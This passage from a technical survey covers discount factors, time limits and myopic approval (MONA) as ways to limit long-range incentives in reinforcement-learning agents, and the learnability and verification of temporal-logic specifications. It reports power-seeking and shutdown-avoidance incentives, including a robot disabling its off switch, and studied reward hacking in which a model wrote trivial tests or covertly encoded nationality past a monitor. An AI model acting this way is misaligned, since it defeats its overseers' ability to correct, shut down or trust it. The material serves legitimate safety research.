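The lift scheme is one example, and a designer would like to know how common such incentives are. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, study what is optimal across many reward functions at once. They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

where R is a random reward function and V*_R(s, γ) is the highest discounted reward an agent can expect from s onwards. The definition subtracts R(s) because the agent can't control the reward for the state it is already in. The factor in front turns the remainder into an average per step.

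Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. A shutdown state that the agent can never leave has power 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay for good or move to a neighboring state and stay there has power 2/3. If the agent can visit the neighboring state but must come straight back, power falls from about 2/3 when γ is near 0, where the agent counts almost nothing beyond the next step, to 7/12 as γ approaches 1.

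One of the theorems applies at every discount factor γ. Suppose one action leaves open a copy of every option that another action offers, and perhaps more. Then, under some conditions on the environment, the first action is optimal at least as often as the second across all permutations of the rewards among the states. Few environments have the exact symmetry the theorem requires.

The theorems that cover more environments assume that the agent maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future, which corresponds to γ = 1. Such agents tend to end up in the larger set of final states or cycles, so they tend to avoid shutdown, which leads to only one final state. In Turner and colleagues' Pac-Man example, a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of outcomes. Power varies continuously with γ, so an action that strictly seeks power at γ = 1 also does so at values close enough to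 1. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents with γ near 1 accumulate resources at others' expense.

A small example shows how much γ can matter. The robot can switch itself off now, or it can walk down a corridor of d states and then settle for ever in any of 99 rooms. Rewards are again independent and uniform. The probability that walking on is optimal works out at 1/2 + 0.49·γ^d:

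| Length of corridor | 1 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.5 | 0.745 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| γ = 0.9 | 0.941 | 0.671 | 0.500 |
| γ = 0.99 | 0.985 | 0.943 | 0.679 |

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, options one step away still give the robot a reason to stay switched on, but options 100 steps away give it practically none. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), suggests more generally that greedier optimal policies might accumulate short-term power, while Blackwell-optimal policies, which remain optimal as γ approaches 1, might accumulate long-term power.

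Averages over random rewards can also understate the incentive to avoid shutdown for a robot with a specific task. If the delivery robot earns a reward at step 3 and nothing when it is off, it does better by avoiding shutdown for those three steps at any γ above 0. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the results from optimal policies to a wide range of decision-making procedures.

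### A time limit that ends in shutdown

Discounting never reduces a later reward's weight to zero, so a large enough reward can always outweigh the delay. A hard time limit gives no weight to rewards that come after it. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, David Dalrymple (writing as davidad) includes this idea among the hypotheses behind a plan for safe AI and calls it the time-bounded optimization thesis. He was "pretty confident" that designers can put time bounds on reinforcement learning so that high-performing agents avoid lock-in, meaning that they don't fix the future in ways people can't later undo.

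Kolly and Segerie, in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, describe a reward that would turn negative after a set time unless the agent had stopped and moved to a shutdown state. They point to a construction that guarantees a minimum probability of shutdown. Suppose the task lasts T steps, with rewards between r_min and r_max at each step, and an agent still running afterwards receives a penalty of C·T·(r_max − r_min). The proof also assumes that some policy is certain to shut down in time. Compared with that policy, an agent that keeps running can gain at most T·(r_max − r_min). An optimal policy's expected penalty can't exceed that gain, so the policy shuts down in time with probability at least 1 − 1/C, or 99% for C = 100.

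With a limit of T steps and no discount, the lift scheme increases the robot's total income only if m exceeds T/(T − 100). It never does so when T is 100 or less. The scheme has to multiply the robot's income by more than 11 when T is 110, but only by more than 3 when T is 150 and about 1.1 when T is 1,000. A time limit therefore rules out schemes longer than the limit, but its effect on shorter schemes weakens quickly as the limit increases.

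The plan's proposed time limits range from a minute to decades. Kolly and Segerie give the example of a week for the high-level policy that assigns tasks and a minute for the narrow agents that carry them out. In davidad's own draft, the project's founders might allow the top-level policy some decades, weighing the harm of lock-in over that period against the time needed for a more ambitious solution to alignment. Almost any scheme could be carried out within decades, so the safety of that policy would have to come from formal verification. Davidad has since replaced most of the draft with his Safeguarded AI programme.

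Even a short time limit doesn't make an agent accept an early shutdown. Suppose a robot has ten minutes, earns 1 per minute of work, and could spend the first two minutes disabling its off switch. If it leaves the switch alone, there is a probability p that someone turns it off before it earns anything. It expects to earn 10(1 − p) by leaving the switch alone and 8 by disabling it, so it disables the switch whenever p is above 0.2. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, so that an agent doesn't prefer a longer run to a shorter one.

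Other agents can also give an agent with a time limit reasons to act in ways that have long-term effects. A company with no time limit might help the robot today in return for control of the lifts next year, and the robot loses nothing by agreeing because next year comes after its deadline. A heavily discounting agent has a similar incentive to accept. An agent with a deadline may also build a successor that has none, if the successor is useful before the deadline. And if the agent can't be sure that its clock is right or that it has shut down, it has a reason to leave something running to make certain. A time limit doesn't remove the incentives for long-range schemes that already exist in the environment, though it creates none itself.

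### Approval one step at a time

Myopic training shortens the horizon to a single step. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, combine it with an overseer's foresight. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step the agent maximizes

r_I + r_A

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action helps later on. Training uses nothing that actually happens afterwards to adjust the action. This is the same as setting γ to 0, except that the approval term lets the agent learn long plans that make sense to the overseer.

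MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an unwanted strategy whose steps work only in combination. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning has an incentive to control all its later states and rewards, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only its current state, reward and approval. A MONA agent still has a reason to mislead the overseer about its current action.

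They compared the two kinds of training in three environments, with the same rewards for both:

- **Coding.** A Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code, which those tests graded. Ordinary training produced trivially easy tests and code that passed them but did badly on hidden, better tests. MONA earned less reward in training and did better on the hidden tests.
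- **Loans.** The model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided from the rewritten text alone. In the artificial data, the right decision matched nationality every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. Ordinary training scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality, while a monitor found almost no mention of it. The model had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. MONA's decisions didn't depend on nationality.
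- **Boxes.** An agent on a grid earned 1 for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it saw this happen. An agent that blocked the camera with one box could collect twice. The one-step agent never learned this trick, and it became more common as the researchers lengthened the horizon.

The box experiment also shows why one might choose a horizon longer than one step. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task reliably, but even with a lot of noise, there was some horizon at which it performed well without using the trick. Farquhar and colleagues contrast such a horizon with discounting because the horizon values near rewards highly and gives no direct weight to rewards beyond it. Later rewards can still influence the agent indirectly, since they shape its future actions.

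The coding result depends partly on who grades the first step. Easy tests can be perfectly correct, so a one-step agent could still write them. In an interview with AXRP podcast host Daniel Filan, David Lindner, a member of the MONA team, said he thought the language model grading the tests probably also favored comprehensive ones, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. MONA removes the reward an easy test would bring at the next step, but the preference for a good test has to come from the overseer.

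The overseer's approval must also not depend on real outcomes. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers based approval on what happened when a frozen model completed the task, and the agent again learned to covertly include nationality in its summaries. Filan raised a related objection with Lindner, which he credited to Richard Ngo. An overseer who judges the first paragraph of a book by imagining the finished book may approve because it will sell, without noticing that it will be propaganda. Lindner accepted that the best policy under MONA could exploit this but thought training was unlikely to find it. Filan said the problem arises only if the overseer foresees the high reward but not what is wrong with how it is achieved. Lindner expected this to be rare for a human thinking a plan through, but conceded that a prediction market could make this mistake.

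### Harms beyond the horizon

All three mechanisms limit what an agent will do to gain a later reward, but they give it no reason to avoid causing later harm as a side effect. The robot that cracks its battery on the rubble is taking a shortcut whose harm comes later, rather than scheming.

| Mechanism | Late harms that still count | Late harms that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | Those large enough to outweigh the discount | Slow harms of moderate size |
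| Time limit | Those before the limit | All those after it, whatever their size |
| MONA | Those the overseer foresees, at any delay | Those the overseer doesn't foresee |

The time limit is the worst of the three for a leak that would burn down the building a year from now, because a penalty that comes after the limit cannot affect the robot's behavior. MONA handles the same leak well if the overseer knows that rubble cracks batteries.

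A designer can shorten only the reward horizon and leave the safety requirement undiscounted. This works for the robot on a known map, but in an uncertain world it brings back part of the original problem. An agent that maximizes the probability that nothing ever goes wrong has a reason to guard against threats at step 10,000, and controlling the lifts might help with that. It is safer to require only that this probability stay above a threshold, or to count only violations the agent causes. Davidad's draft includes something like the second option for an initial period after deployment, counting only the effect of the agent's own actions on the safety criteria.

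Short horizons also make agents less useful. Farquhar and colleagues cite move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which baffled experts at the time and which an overseer would probably not have rewarded. Lindner replies that people can judge work they couldn't have produced. He often recognizes a good research proposal that he wouldn't have thought of, so his approval could train an agent that does research better than he does. Filan, who follows computer Go, adds that commentators seemed to grasp move 37 fairly well once they had seen it, and suggests testing the question by training a Go program on the approval of a strong amateur. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think monitoring is the better option.

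Time-limited agents can complete long projects if a coordinator divides the work among them, as in Kolly and Segerie's scheme of minute-long tasks. But then the coordinator's horizon is the one that matters, and the coordinator has the most influence of any part of the system.

The most serious objection is that a discount factor, a deadline or an approval score determines which behavior training reinforces, but the resulting agent may still pursue something else. Farquhar and colleagues note that language models write coherent paragraphs although their training rewards them one token at a time, and that a model with a "character" may attempt reward hacks its training never encouraged. Lindner agreed with Filan that MONA mostly addresses bad behavior that training rewards, rather than bad aims a model acquires in some other way.

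Davidad proposes checking the trained policy itself. If a verifier proves that the policy meets a formal specification, the proof rules out violations even if training didn't instill the intended objective. The guarantee then depends on the specification, the model of the world and the verifier. Kolly and Segerie wrote in 2023 that model checking for agents trained by reinforcement learning worked only in simple environments, and they were unsure whether anyone could scale it up within a few years.

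## Learning a policy when the environment is unknown

Verifiers and planners that compute exact answers need to know the probability of every transition. A robot in a new building doesn't know these probabilities, so it has to learn a policy by trial and error. This gives designers another reason to discount. An undiscounted "always safe" objective often describes what a designer wants better than a discounted one, but its value can depend on risks too small for any fixed number of trials to reveal.

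### Sensitivity to small probabilities

Suppose a policy causes a violation with probability p at each step, starting at step 0. G safe then has value 1 if p = 0 and value 0 if p > 0, as with the guard robot that must never leave its post.

The discounted requirement changes gradually. The first violation comes at step k with probability p(1 − p)^k, and that path is worth 1 − λ^k. The expected value of G_η safe is therefore

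1 − p/(1 − λ(1 − p))

| Violation chance p per step | G safe | G_η safe, λ = 0.9 | G_η safe, λ = 0.99 | G_η safe, λ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.909 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.990 | 0.909 | 0.500 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.908 | 0.497 | 0.090 |

The value falls to about half when p, the risk of a violation per step, equals 1 − λ, and much smaller risks barely affect it. With λ = 0.99 and a margin of 0.01, the agent can ignore any risk below about one in 10,000 per step. Ruling out a larger risk with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 trials without a violation.

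In training, a slightly risky policy can look the same as a perfectly safe one. If a robot spills once in 100,000 steps, an engineer who watches 10,000 steps will probably see no spill. The robot's policy is near-optimal under the discounted objective, so by that standard the engineer can stop training. Whether the policy is good enough depends on how many steps the robot will run.

### What no learner can guarantee

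An algorithm is probably approximately correct (PAC) for an objective if, for any margin ε and failure probability δ, it finds an ε-optimal policy, meaning one whose value is at most ε below the best achievable, with probability at least 1 − δ after some number of samples N. This number may depend on the number of states and actions, the formula, ε and δ, but not on the transition probabilities, which the agent doesn't know.

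Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether it holds. "Safe for the next two steps" and "reach the desk within ten steps" meet this condition, but F goal (eventually reach the goal) and G safe (always stay safe) do not.

The argument uses two environments. In both, the agent starts in a state g and has two actions. One action leads to a good state h with probability p, and the other leads to a bad state q with probability p. Otherwise the agent stays in g. The environments differ only in which action leads to which state. The task is F h, so the right policy always takes the action that leads to h and succeeds with probability 1, while always taking the other action succeeds with probability 0.

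Until the agent sees a transition out of g, it can only guess which environment it is in. The chance of seeing one within N samples is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is about 0.001 for a million samples and p = 10^−9. For any N the algorithm fixes in advance, p can be so small that the agent will probably never see the transition in its samples. The same pair of environments causes this problem when the task is G ¬q. A simulator that lets the agent sample any state doesn't help, because only samples from g can distinguish the two environments.

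Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, proved the impossibility for safety and reachability at about the same time. They also showed that no translation of these objectives into discounted rewards is robust. A robust translation would ensure that a near-optimal policy for the reward always yields a near-optimal policy for the formula. Without one, a learner can have a sound guarantee about reward but none about safety.

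Yang and colleagues sort the ways around their result into four groups. A designer can set a deadline, accept a confidence interval that may turn out to be useless, assume something about the environment, or change the objective. The usual assumption about the environment is a lower limit on the nonzero transition probabilities. If every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.001, then trying an action 4,603 times without a violation shows with 99% confidence that the action cannot immediately cause one. This assumption works well for a board game with dice, but it is hard to see where such a limit would come from for a physical robot.

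### Why discounted LTL is learnable

Discounting belongs to the last group. In their 2023 paper, Alur and colleagues prove that a PAC algorithm exists for discounted LTL if every temporal operator has an exponential discount. Their version of the logic also discounts X. The proof has four steps:

1. Choose a horizon T of at least log ε / log λ_max, where λ_max is the largest discount factor in the formula. Two paths that agree up to step T then differ in value by at most ε.
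2. Unroll the MDP for T steps, so that each state also records all the labels the agent has seen.
3. At step T, pay the agent the formula's value on the recorded labels as a single reward.
4. Run an existing PAC algorithm for tasks of fixed length. An ε-optimal policy for the unrolled task gives a 2ε-optimal policy for the original one.

With ε = 0.01, the horizon T is 44 steps for λ_max = 0.9 and 459 for λ_max = 0.99. From step T on, even a violation that is certain to happen changes the value by at most 0.01. This bound makes discounted LTL learnable, but it also lets the agent overlook late violations.

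The algorithm in the proof isn't practical. Even with one proposition and T = 44, there are about 18 trillion possible label histories. For G_η safe, the agent only needs to remember whether a violation has occurred and how many steps have passed, but the general construction doesn't use this.

The result also doesn't cover G safe ∧ F_η goal, the objective that keeps the delivery robot off the shortcut, because its G has no discount. The argument of Yang and colleagues extends to this formula. Suppose the robot delivers at step 1 and can then park in one of two bays. The first is safe, and in the second something hits the robot with a tiny probability at each step. With λ = 0.9, the objective has value 0.9 in the first bay and 0 in the second, but no fixed number of trials is enough to distinguish them. A designer who wants both this objective and a learning guarantee has to add a deadline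 or an assumption about the environment.

### Memory and a common discount factor

For discounted LTL, learning a near-optimal policy is easier in one respect than finding an optimal one. Alur and colleagues show that an optimal policy can require the agent to count without limit, whereas an optimal policy for plain LTL in a known MDP needs only finite memory.

Their example fits a robot that waits for a lift, charges and then makes a delivery. The wait has a random length k₀, and the robot chooses the number of charging steps k₁. The objective is F_{0.8} G_{0.9} charging ∧ F_{0.9} goal, where the subscripts are the discount factors. Under this objective, the robot should start charging soon, charge for a long time and deliver early. The objective's value is the smaller of 0.8^k₀ · (1 − 0.9^k₁) and 0.9^(k₀+k₁).

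Charging for longer raises the first number and lowers the second, so the best k₁ is roughly where they meet. That point depends on the length of the wait, because the two discount factors shrink at different speeds. The best charge lasts 7 steps after a wait of 1 step, 13 steps after a wait of 10, and 55 steps after a wait of 50. An optimal robot must therefore remember the exact length of the wait, however long it was. A robot that stops counting at 50 loses almost nothing, because by then the objective is worth only about 0.00001. For any positive margin, some policy with finite memory comes within that margin of the optimal value.

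The problem disappears if all operators share one discount factor λ. For every such formula, Alur and colleagues construct a reward machine, a finite automaton that pays a reward at each step, whose discounted total equals the formula's value on every path. For G_λ safe, the machine pays 1 − λ at each step until the first violation and nothing afterwards. If the first violation comes at step k, the total is

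(1 − λ)(1 + λ + ... + λ^(k−1)) = 1 − λ^k

To negate a formula, the construction replaces each reward c with (1 − λ) − c. For "or", it must produce rewards that add up to the larger of two discounted totals, before either total is final. The combined machine runs both component machines and records how far one is ahead, divided by λ^n at step n. Neither component can add more than λ^n to its total from then on, so once the recorded lead reaches 1, the one behind can't overtake the other. The combined machine then drops the one behind, which keeps the number of states finite.

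Alur and colleagues compare four kinds of objective:

| Objective | Memory an optimal policy needs | Optimal policy when the MDP is known | PAC learning when it is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward machine with discounted rewards | Finite | Algorithm exists | Possible |
| LTL | Finite | Algorithm exists | Impossible |
| Discounted LTL | Can be infinite | Open problem | Possible |
| Discounted LTL with one common factor | Finite | Algorithm exists | Possible |

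The last row follows from the first because the translation turns the formula into a reward machine, which any standard learner for discounted rewards can use.

Because the translation is exact, it also preserves the formula's faults. Under F_λ goal ∧ G_λ safe, which uses the same discount factor for both parts, the delivery robot takes the shortcut if the battery leaks at step 5 or later. During training, the engineer would see the robot's return rise from 0.349 to 0.387 as it switched to the shortcut. The return would not show the leak, so the engineer needs to log violations separately.

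### Learning plain LTL through a product

Many researchers keep the undiscounted formula, give up the PAC guarantee and look for a reward that leads an ordinary learner to the right policy. They start from the product of the environment and a Büchi automaton, with a reward for reaching an accepting state.

Some specifications require a Büchi automaton with nondeterministic choices. For FG y, "eventually stay in the yellow zone forever", the choice is when to treat the stay as permanent. A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton restricts these choices to special jumps from one deterministic part to another. In the product, each jump becomes an extra action for the agent. For FG y, if the agent leaves the yellow zone after jumping, the automaton enters a failure state permanently.

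Earlier methods used Rabin automata, which require a path to visit one set of states infinitely often and another only finitely often. Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2020) point out in *Synthesis of Discounted-Reward Optimal Policies for Markov Decision Processes* that learning with rewards based on these automata can fail to find a policy that satisfies the formula with probability 1, even when one exists.

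The learner doesn't need the transition probabilities to use the product. After each real step, the software reads the new state's labels, updates the automaton and gives the agent the pair of states. But the obvious reward, 1 for each visit to an accepting state with an ordinary discount γ, can produce a bad policy. Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, give an example with two actions:

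- Action A certainly leads to a loop that visits an accepting state every second step.
- Action B leads with probability α to an accepting state that the agent visits at every step, and otherwise to a trap.

A satisfies the formula with probability 1 and B with probability α. Their discounted rewards are 1/(1 − γ²) and α/(1 − γ), so the agent prefers B whenever α is above 1/(1 + γ). At γ = 0.99 and α = 0.6, A earns about 50 and B earns 60. The training curve looks excellent even though 40% of episodes end in the trap. Raising γ eventually yields a Blackwell-optimal policy for the reward, but here it makes the problem worse by lowering the threshold for α towards 1/2, the figure that Voloshin and colleagues give for every γ.

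*Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) combines the product with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state. Its surrogate reward uses two discount factors instead of one. In an accepting state, the agent receives 1 − γ_B and the learner discounts the future by γ_B. In any other state, the agent receives nothing and the learner discounts by γ, which is much closer to 1.

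In the example, B is now worth α and A is worth (1 − γ_B)/(1 − γ_B·γ). With γ_B = 0.99, the agent prefers B only if α is above this value:

| γ | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.9999 | 0.99999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent prefers B if α is above | 0.503 | 0.910 | 0.990 | 0.999 |

As γ approaches 1, the agent's preferences approach the right ones. How close γ must be depends on the environment. If A's loop takes 10,000 steps instead of two, then even at γ = 0.99999 the agent prefers B for any α above 0.096. *Reinforcement Learning of Control Policy for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (Oura, Sakakibara and Ushio, 2020) likewise shows that its method can learn an optimal policy when the discount factor is "sufficiently close to one". Alur, Bansal and colleagues observe that some of these methods come with a proof that a suitable parameter exists but no way to compute it. The impossibility results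 explain why, since a general rule for choosing the parameter in advance could amount to the guarantee they rule out.

### Discounting only on progress

Voloshin and colleagues go further and set the discount outside accepting states to exactly 1, which they call eventual discounting. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each visit to an accepting state, and each visit multiplies the weight of all later rewards by γ. Time between visits does not reduce later rewards. A path that satisfies the formula makes infinitely many visits and so earns 1 + γ + γ² + ... = 1/(1 − γ), whether its loop takes two steps or 10,000. In the example above, A earns 1/(1 − γ) and B earns α/(1 − γ), so the agent chooses A for every α below 1.

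Eventual discounting also corrects the delivery robot's choice on its original map, where the ramp spills the load with probability 0.1. For F goal ∧ G ¬spill, the ramp is worth 0.9/(1 − γ) and the corridor is worth 1/(1 − γ), so the robot takes the corridor at every γ. With an ordinary discount, it took the ramp at any γ below 0.9.

Paths that fail after some progress still distort the result, because they earn a reward for the visits they made. Voloshin and colleagues prove that the learned objective's optimal policy falls short of the highest achievable probability by at most

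2 · log(1/γ) · O

where O is the largest expected number of accepting visits that any policy makes on paths that fail. If O is 10, the bound is 0.2 at γ = 0.99 and 0.02 at γ = 0.999.

For a safety requirement, O can be very large. The automaton for G safe is in an accepting state at every step until the first violation, so each safe step counts as progress and triggers the discount. A path with its first violation at step k has a return of (1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ), which is the value of G_η safe up to a constant. Eventual discounting is therefore the same as ordinary discounting here, and later violations still count for less. A policy with a violation chance of 0.001 per step makes about 1,000 accepting visits before it fails. At γ = 0.99 the bound is about 20, which is useless because two probabilities can differ by at most 1.

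A second problem is that the agent may put the task off forever if waiting carries no penalty, as in So and colleagues' two-state counterexample. An engineer would see episodes run to their time limit despite high value estimates.

Rewards at accepting states are also rare, which slows learning. Voloshin and colleagues address this with counterfactual experience replay, which reuses each recorded trip under other automaton states. Suppose the robot must visit the depot and then the desk. A trip past the desk earns no reward if the robot hasn't been to the depot, but the software can replay it as if the robot had, which gives the learner a successful example. The relabelled data is valid because the building behaves the same way whatever state the automaton is in.

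### Feedback at every step

Another response to rare rewards is to reward the agent according to how close it is to satisfying the formula. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2026) does this for LTL on finite traces, which suits training in episodes. Formulas take values between 0 and 1, as in discounted LTL, but delay doesn't lower them. The paper's algorithm turns a formula into a quantitative reward monitor, an automaton with registers that store running maxima and minima. The reward at each step is the formula's current value. The construction adds states and transitions only in proportion to the formula's length.

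The monitor handles safety formulas separately. After a violation, it gives a fixed reward of zero or less for the rest of the episode, so the agent can't make up for an unsafe act later.

They compared these monitors with Boolean ones, which pay only when the formula holds, and with each environment's hand-written reward. The score is a separate measure of task completion that the agent never sees during training. Half of the 12 environments show the range of results:

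| Environment | Hand-written reward | Boolean monitor | Quantitative monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 99.1% | 4.8% | 94.8% |
| Pendulum | 74.4% | 45.0% | 72.1% |
| Mountain Car | 39.8% | 37.0% | 42.3% |
| Frozen Lake | 58.9% | 62.2% | 59.0% |
| Island Navigation | 96.8% | 76.4% | 76.7% |
| Conveyor Belt | 61.0% | 27.1% | 28.7% |

The quantitative monitor beat the Boolean one in 11 of the 12 environments, but usually by a few points or less. Its large gains came on Acrobot and Pendulum, two control tasks in which partial progress is easy to measure. Its extra feedback barely helped in Island Navigation and Conveyor Belt, two of the grid worlds that DeepMind designed to test safety. The hand-written reward did best in nine environments.

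The Acrobot results also show that a stable training curve can be misleading. The agent with the Boolean monitor met the paper's convergence criterion after about 600 episodes but completed only 4.8% of the task. The agent with the quantitative monitor never met the criterion.

Rewarding the agent with the formula's current value at every step also changes the objective, because the agent then maximizes the sum of those values instead of the final one. Suppose an episode has 100 steps and the formula is F near_desk, where near_desk measures closeness to the desk. One route brings the robot to a closeness of 0.9 at step 10 and ends at a locked door. Another reaches the desk, where closeness is 1, at step 30. If closeness is 0 before those steps and rewards are not discounted, the first route earns 0.9 × 90 = 81 and the second earns 70. The robot therefore goes to the locked door, although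 the formula's final value is 0.9 there and 1 at the desk.

### Episodes that can end early

The alternative is to give the agent a single reward at the end of the episode, 1 if the formula holds and 0 if not. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, work out when discounting this reward does harm. If every episode lasts exactly H steps, the expected discounted reward is γ^H times the probability of satisfying the formula. Since γ^H is the same for all policies, discounting doesn't change their ranking.

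Engineers often end an episode as soon as the agent succeeds or fails beyond recovery. The reward then comes at a random step T, and the agent maximizes the expected value of γ^T over successful episodes. This favors policies that succeed early. The delivery robot's ramp and corridor show the difference:

| γ | Ramp, episode ends early | Corridor, episode ends early | Ramp, fixed 10 steps | Corridor, fixed 10 steps |
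|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.576 | 0.512 | 0.097 | 0.107 |
| 0.95 | 0.812 | 0.857 | 0.539 | 0.599 |

With a discount factor of γ = 0.8, the robot goes up the ramp, even though this setting looks like a harmless way to save computing time. The engineer would see episodes shorten from three steps to two and the success rate settle at 90%.

Adalat and colleagues offer two remedies. The designer can set γ to 1, which is safe because finite episodes have finite total rewards, or choose γ ≥ (1 − ξ)^(1/H), which keeps the discounted reward within ξ of the true probability for every policy. For ξ = 0.01, γ must be at least about 0.999 if episodes last at most 10 steps and 0.99999 if they last at most 1,000.

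The fixed-length theorem assumes exact optimization, and its guarantee is weaker for an agent that is only nearly optimal. At γ = 0.99 and H = 256, γ^H is about 0.076, so an agent within 0.01 of the best discounted reward can be 0.13 below the best probability of satisfying the specification. The theorem also doesn't cover what happens after step H, because G safe on a finite trace means only "safe until the episode ends".

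Adalat and colleagues trained agents in eight multi-agent games, with γ set to 0.99 or 1. For each game, they selected the learner and the agent with the highest satisfaction rate and retested that agent on new episodes. In six games, the agent met its formula in more than 90% of episodes. In the other two, the rates were 82% for harvesting apples without being hit by another player's beam and 50% for collecting a coin of one's own color first. These were the best agents, so typical ones did worse. Five of the eight selected learners used counterfactual replay. The experiments don't isolate the effect of γ, so they support the method as a whole more than the theorem.

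One of the games had a failure that changing the discount factor γ could not fix. A guard had to catch an intruder with probability at least 0.3, but the researchers calculated that this probability was at most about 0.18 in any approximately stable outcome, where neither player could gain more than 0.05 by changing strategy alone. In training, this failure looks like slow learning, so an engineer without that calculation might keep adjusting γ.

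## Verifying specifications on real agents

A good training curve doesn't prove that a policy satisfies its formula, so engineers have to check the policy itself. The methods they can use depend on whether they have a model of the environment. If they do, software can compute the exact probability that a policy satisfies the formula, either for all possible policies or for the one that a neural network has learned. Nobody has such a model for a language-model agent that deals with customers and web pages, so engineers mostly check its actions one at a time.

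### Model checkers and discounting

PRISM and Storm are free programs for checking Markov chains and MDPs. The engineer describes the states, actions and probabilities in a small modelling language, labels some states with propositions, and writes a property to check. Given the delivery robot's map and the property `Pmax=? [ F "goal" ]`, either program computes the highest probability of reaching the desk under any policy, which is 1.

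When a property sets a minimum probability, Storm tests it against the worst policy in the MDP. The property `P>=0.95 [ G !"spill" ]` fails on the robot's map because a robot that takes the ramp avoids a spill with a probability of only 0.9. The corridor policy satisfies the property, but the engineer has to ask for the maximum probability or fix the policy first to find that out.

PRISM and Storm both added discounting late. When Susu (2010) asked in *Discounted rewards and infinite time horizon in PRISM* whether PRISM could discount rewards, its developer Dave Parker replied that it couldn't. In 2022 he was still advising users on which lines of code to change to get discounting. Storm (2025) added discounted properties in version 1.11, and PRISM added discounted rewards in version 4.11, released in October 2026.

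PRISM applies discounting only to accumulated rewards. According to its *Reward-based properties*, users can discount rewards accumulated before a target state, over a fixed number of steps, or for ever. Neither PRISM nor Storm lists discounted LTL among its logics. PRISM's *Syntax And Semantics* lists LTL, CTL and several probabilistic logics, including PCTL, which replaces CTL's path quantifiers with probability bounds, and Storm's list is similar. A designer who wants the exact threshold check of Almagor and colleagues therefore has to find another tool or write one.

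These tools can still handle simple discounted formulas written as rewards. Suppose the delivery robot earns 0.05 for every step it spends at the desk. If it arrives at step k and stays, its total reward with a discount factor of 0.95 is 0.95^k, which is the value of F_η goal. The query `Rmax=? [ C{discount=0.95} ]` then returns 0.857, the value of the corridor route. The reward machines of Alur and colleagues can encode every formula whose operators share one exponential discount factor, but the engineer has to build the machine and add it to the model.

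A step-bounded formula can often replace the discounted one for checking whether every path reaches a given value. The next table gives three examples with η(i) = 0.9^i.

| Discounted requirement | Equivalent without discounting |
|---|---|
| F_η goal is at least 0.35 | The robot reaches the desk by step 9 |
| G_η safe is at least 0.99 | No violation occurs up to step 43 |
| G(request → F_η grant) is at least 0.65 | The server grants every request within 4 steps |

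The third row needs a step-bounded operator inside an LTL formula. Storm has supported this since version 1.7, according to Storm's *Releases*. The same version added lexicographic checking of several objectives, which suits a designer who ranks safety above the task.

### A learned policy for three bridges

COOL-MC, a tool built around Storm, checks policies that a neural network has learned. It starts in the initial state, queries the network for an action, and adds only the states that this action can lead to. It then repeats this for each new state. Storm can then check the resulting Markov chain, which is usually much smaller than the full MDP.

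Gross (2026) applies the tool COOL-MC to an agent that maintains three bridges for 20 years.

The probability that any bridge fails within the 20 years must be at most 5%. This rule is written as P≤0.05(F failed), where "failed" is true when at least one bridge has a condition rating of 0.

In the model, each bridge has a rating from 0 to 9 and starts at 7, 8 or 9. A neglected bridge loses at most one point a year, and it decays faster as its condition worsens. Each year the agent chooses, for each bridge, between doing nothing (cost 0), minor maintenance (1), major maintenance (2) and replacement (4), with a budget of 10 for every four years. The state also records the remaining budget and the year.

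Gross trained a network with four layers of 512 neurons on this model, with a discount factor of 0.99. The reward favored keeping the bridges standing and spending little. COOL-MC then gave these results for the trained policy:

| Event within 20 years | Probability | States in the chain | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bridge fails | 3.55% | 27,856 | 51 s |
| A bridge reaches critical condition | 11.9% | 13,766 | 20 s |
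| A bridge reaches poor condition | 36.2% | 5,174 | 6.5 s |
| The budget runs out | 0.0001% | 27,033 | 57 s |

The policy passes the 5% rule but is far from optimal, because another policy in the same model reduces the probability of failure to 0. The full MDP has 156,579 states and about 51 million transitions, while the chain for the first query has only 227,468 transitions. The chains for poor and critical condition are even smaller because COOL-MC stops exploring a path once the event has happened.

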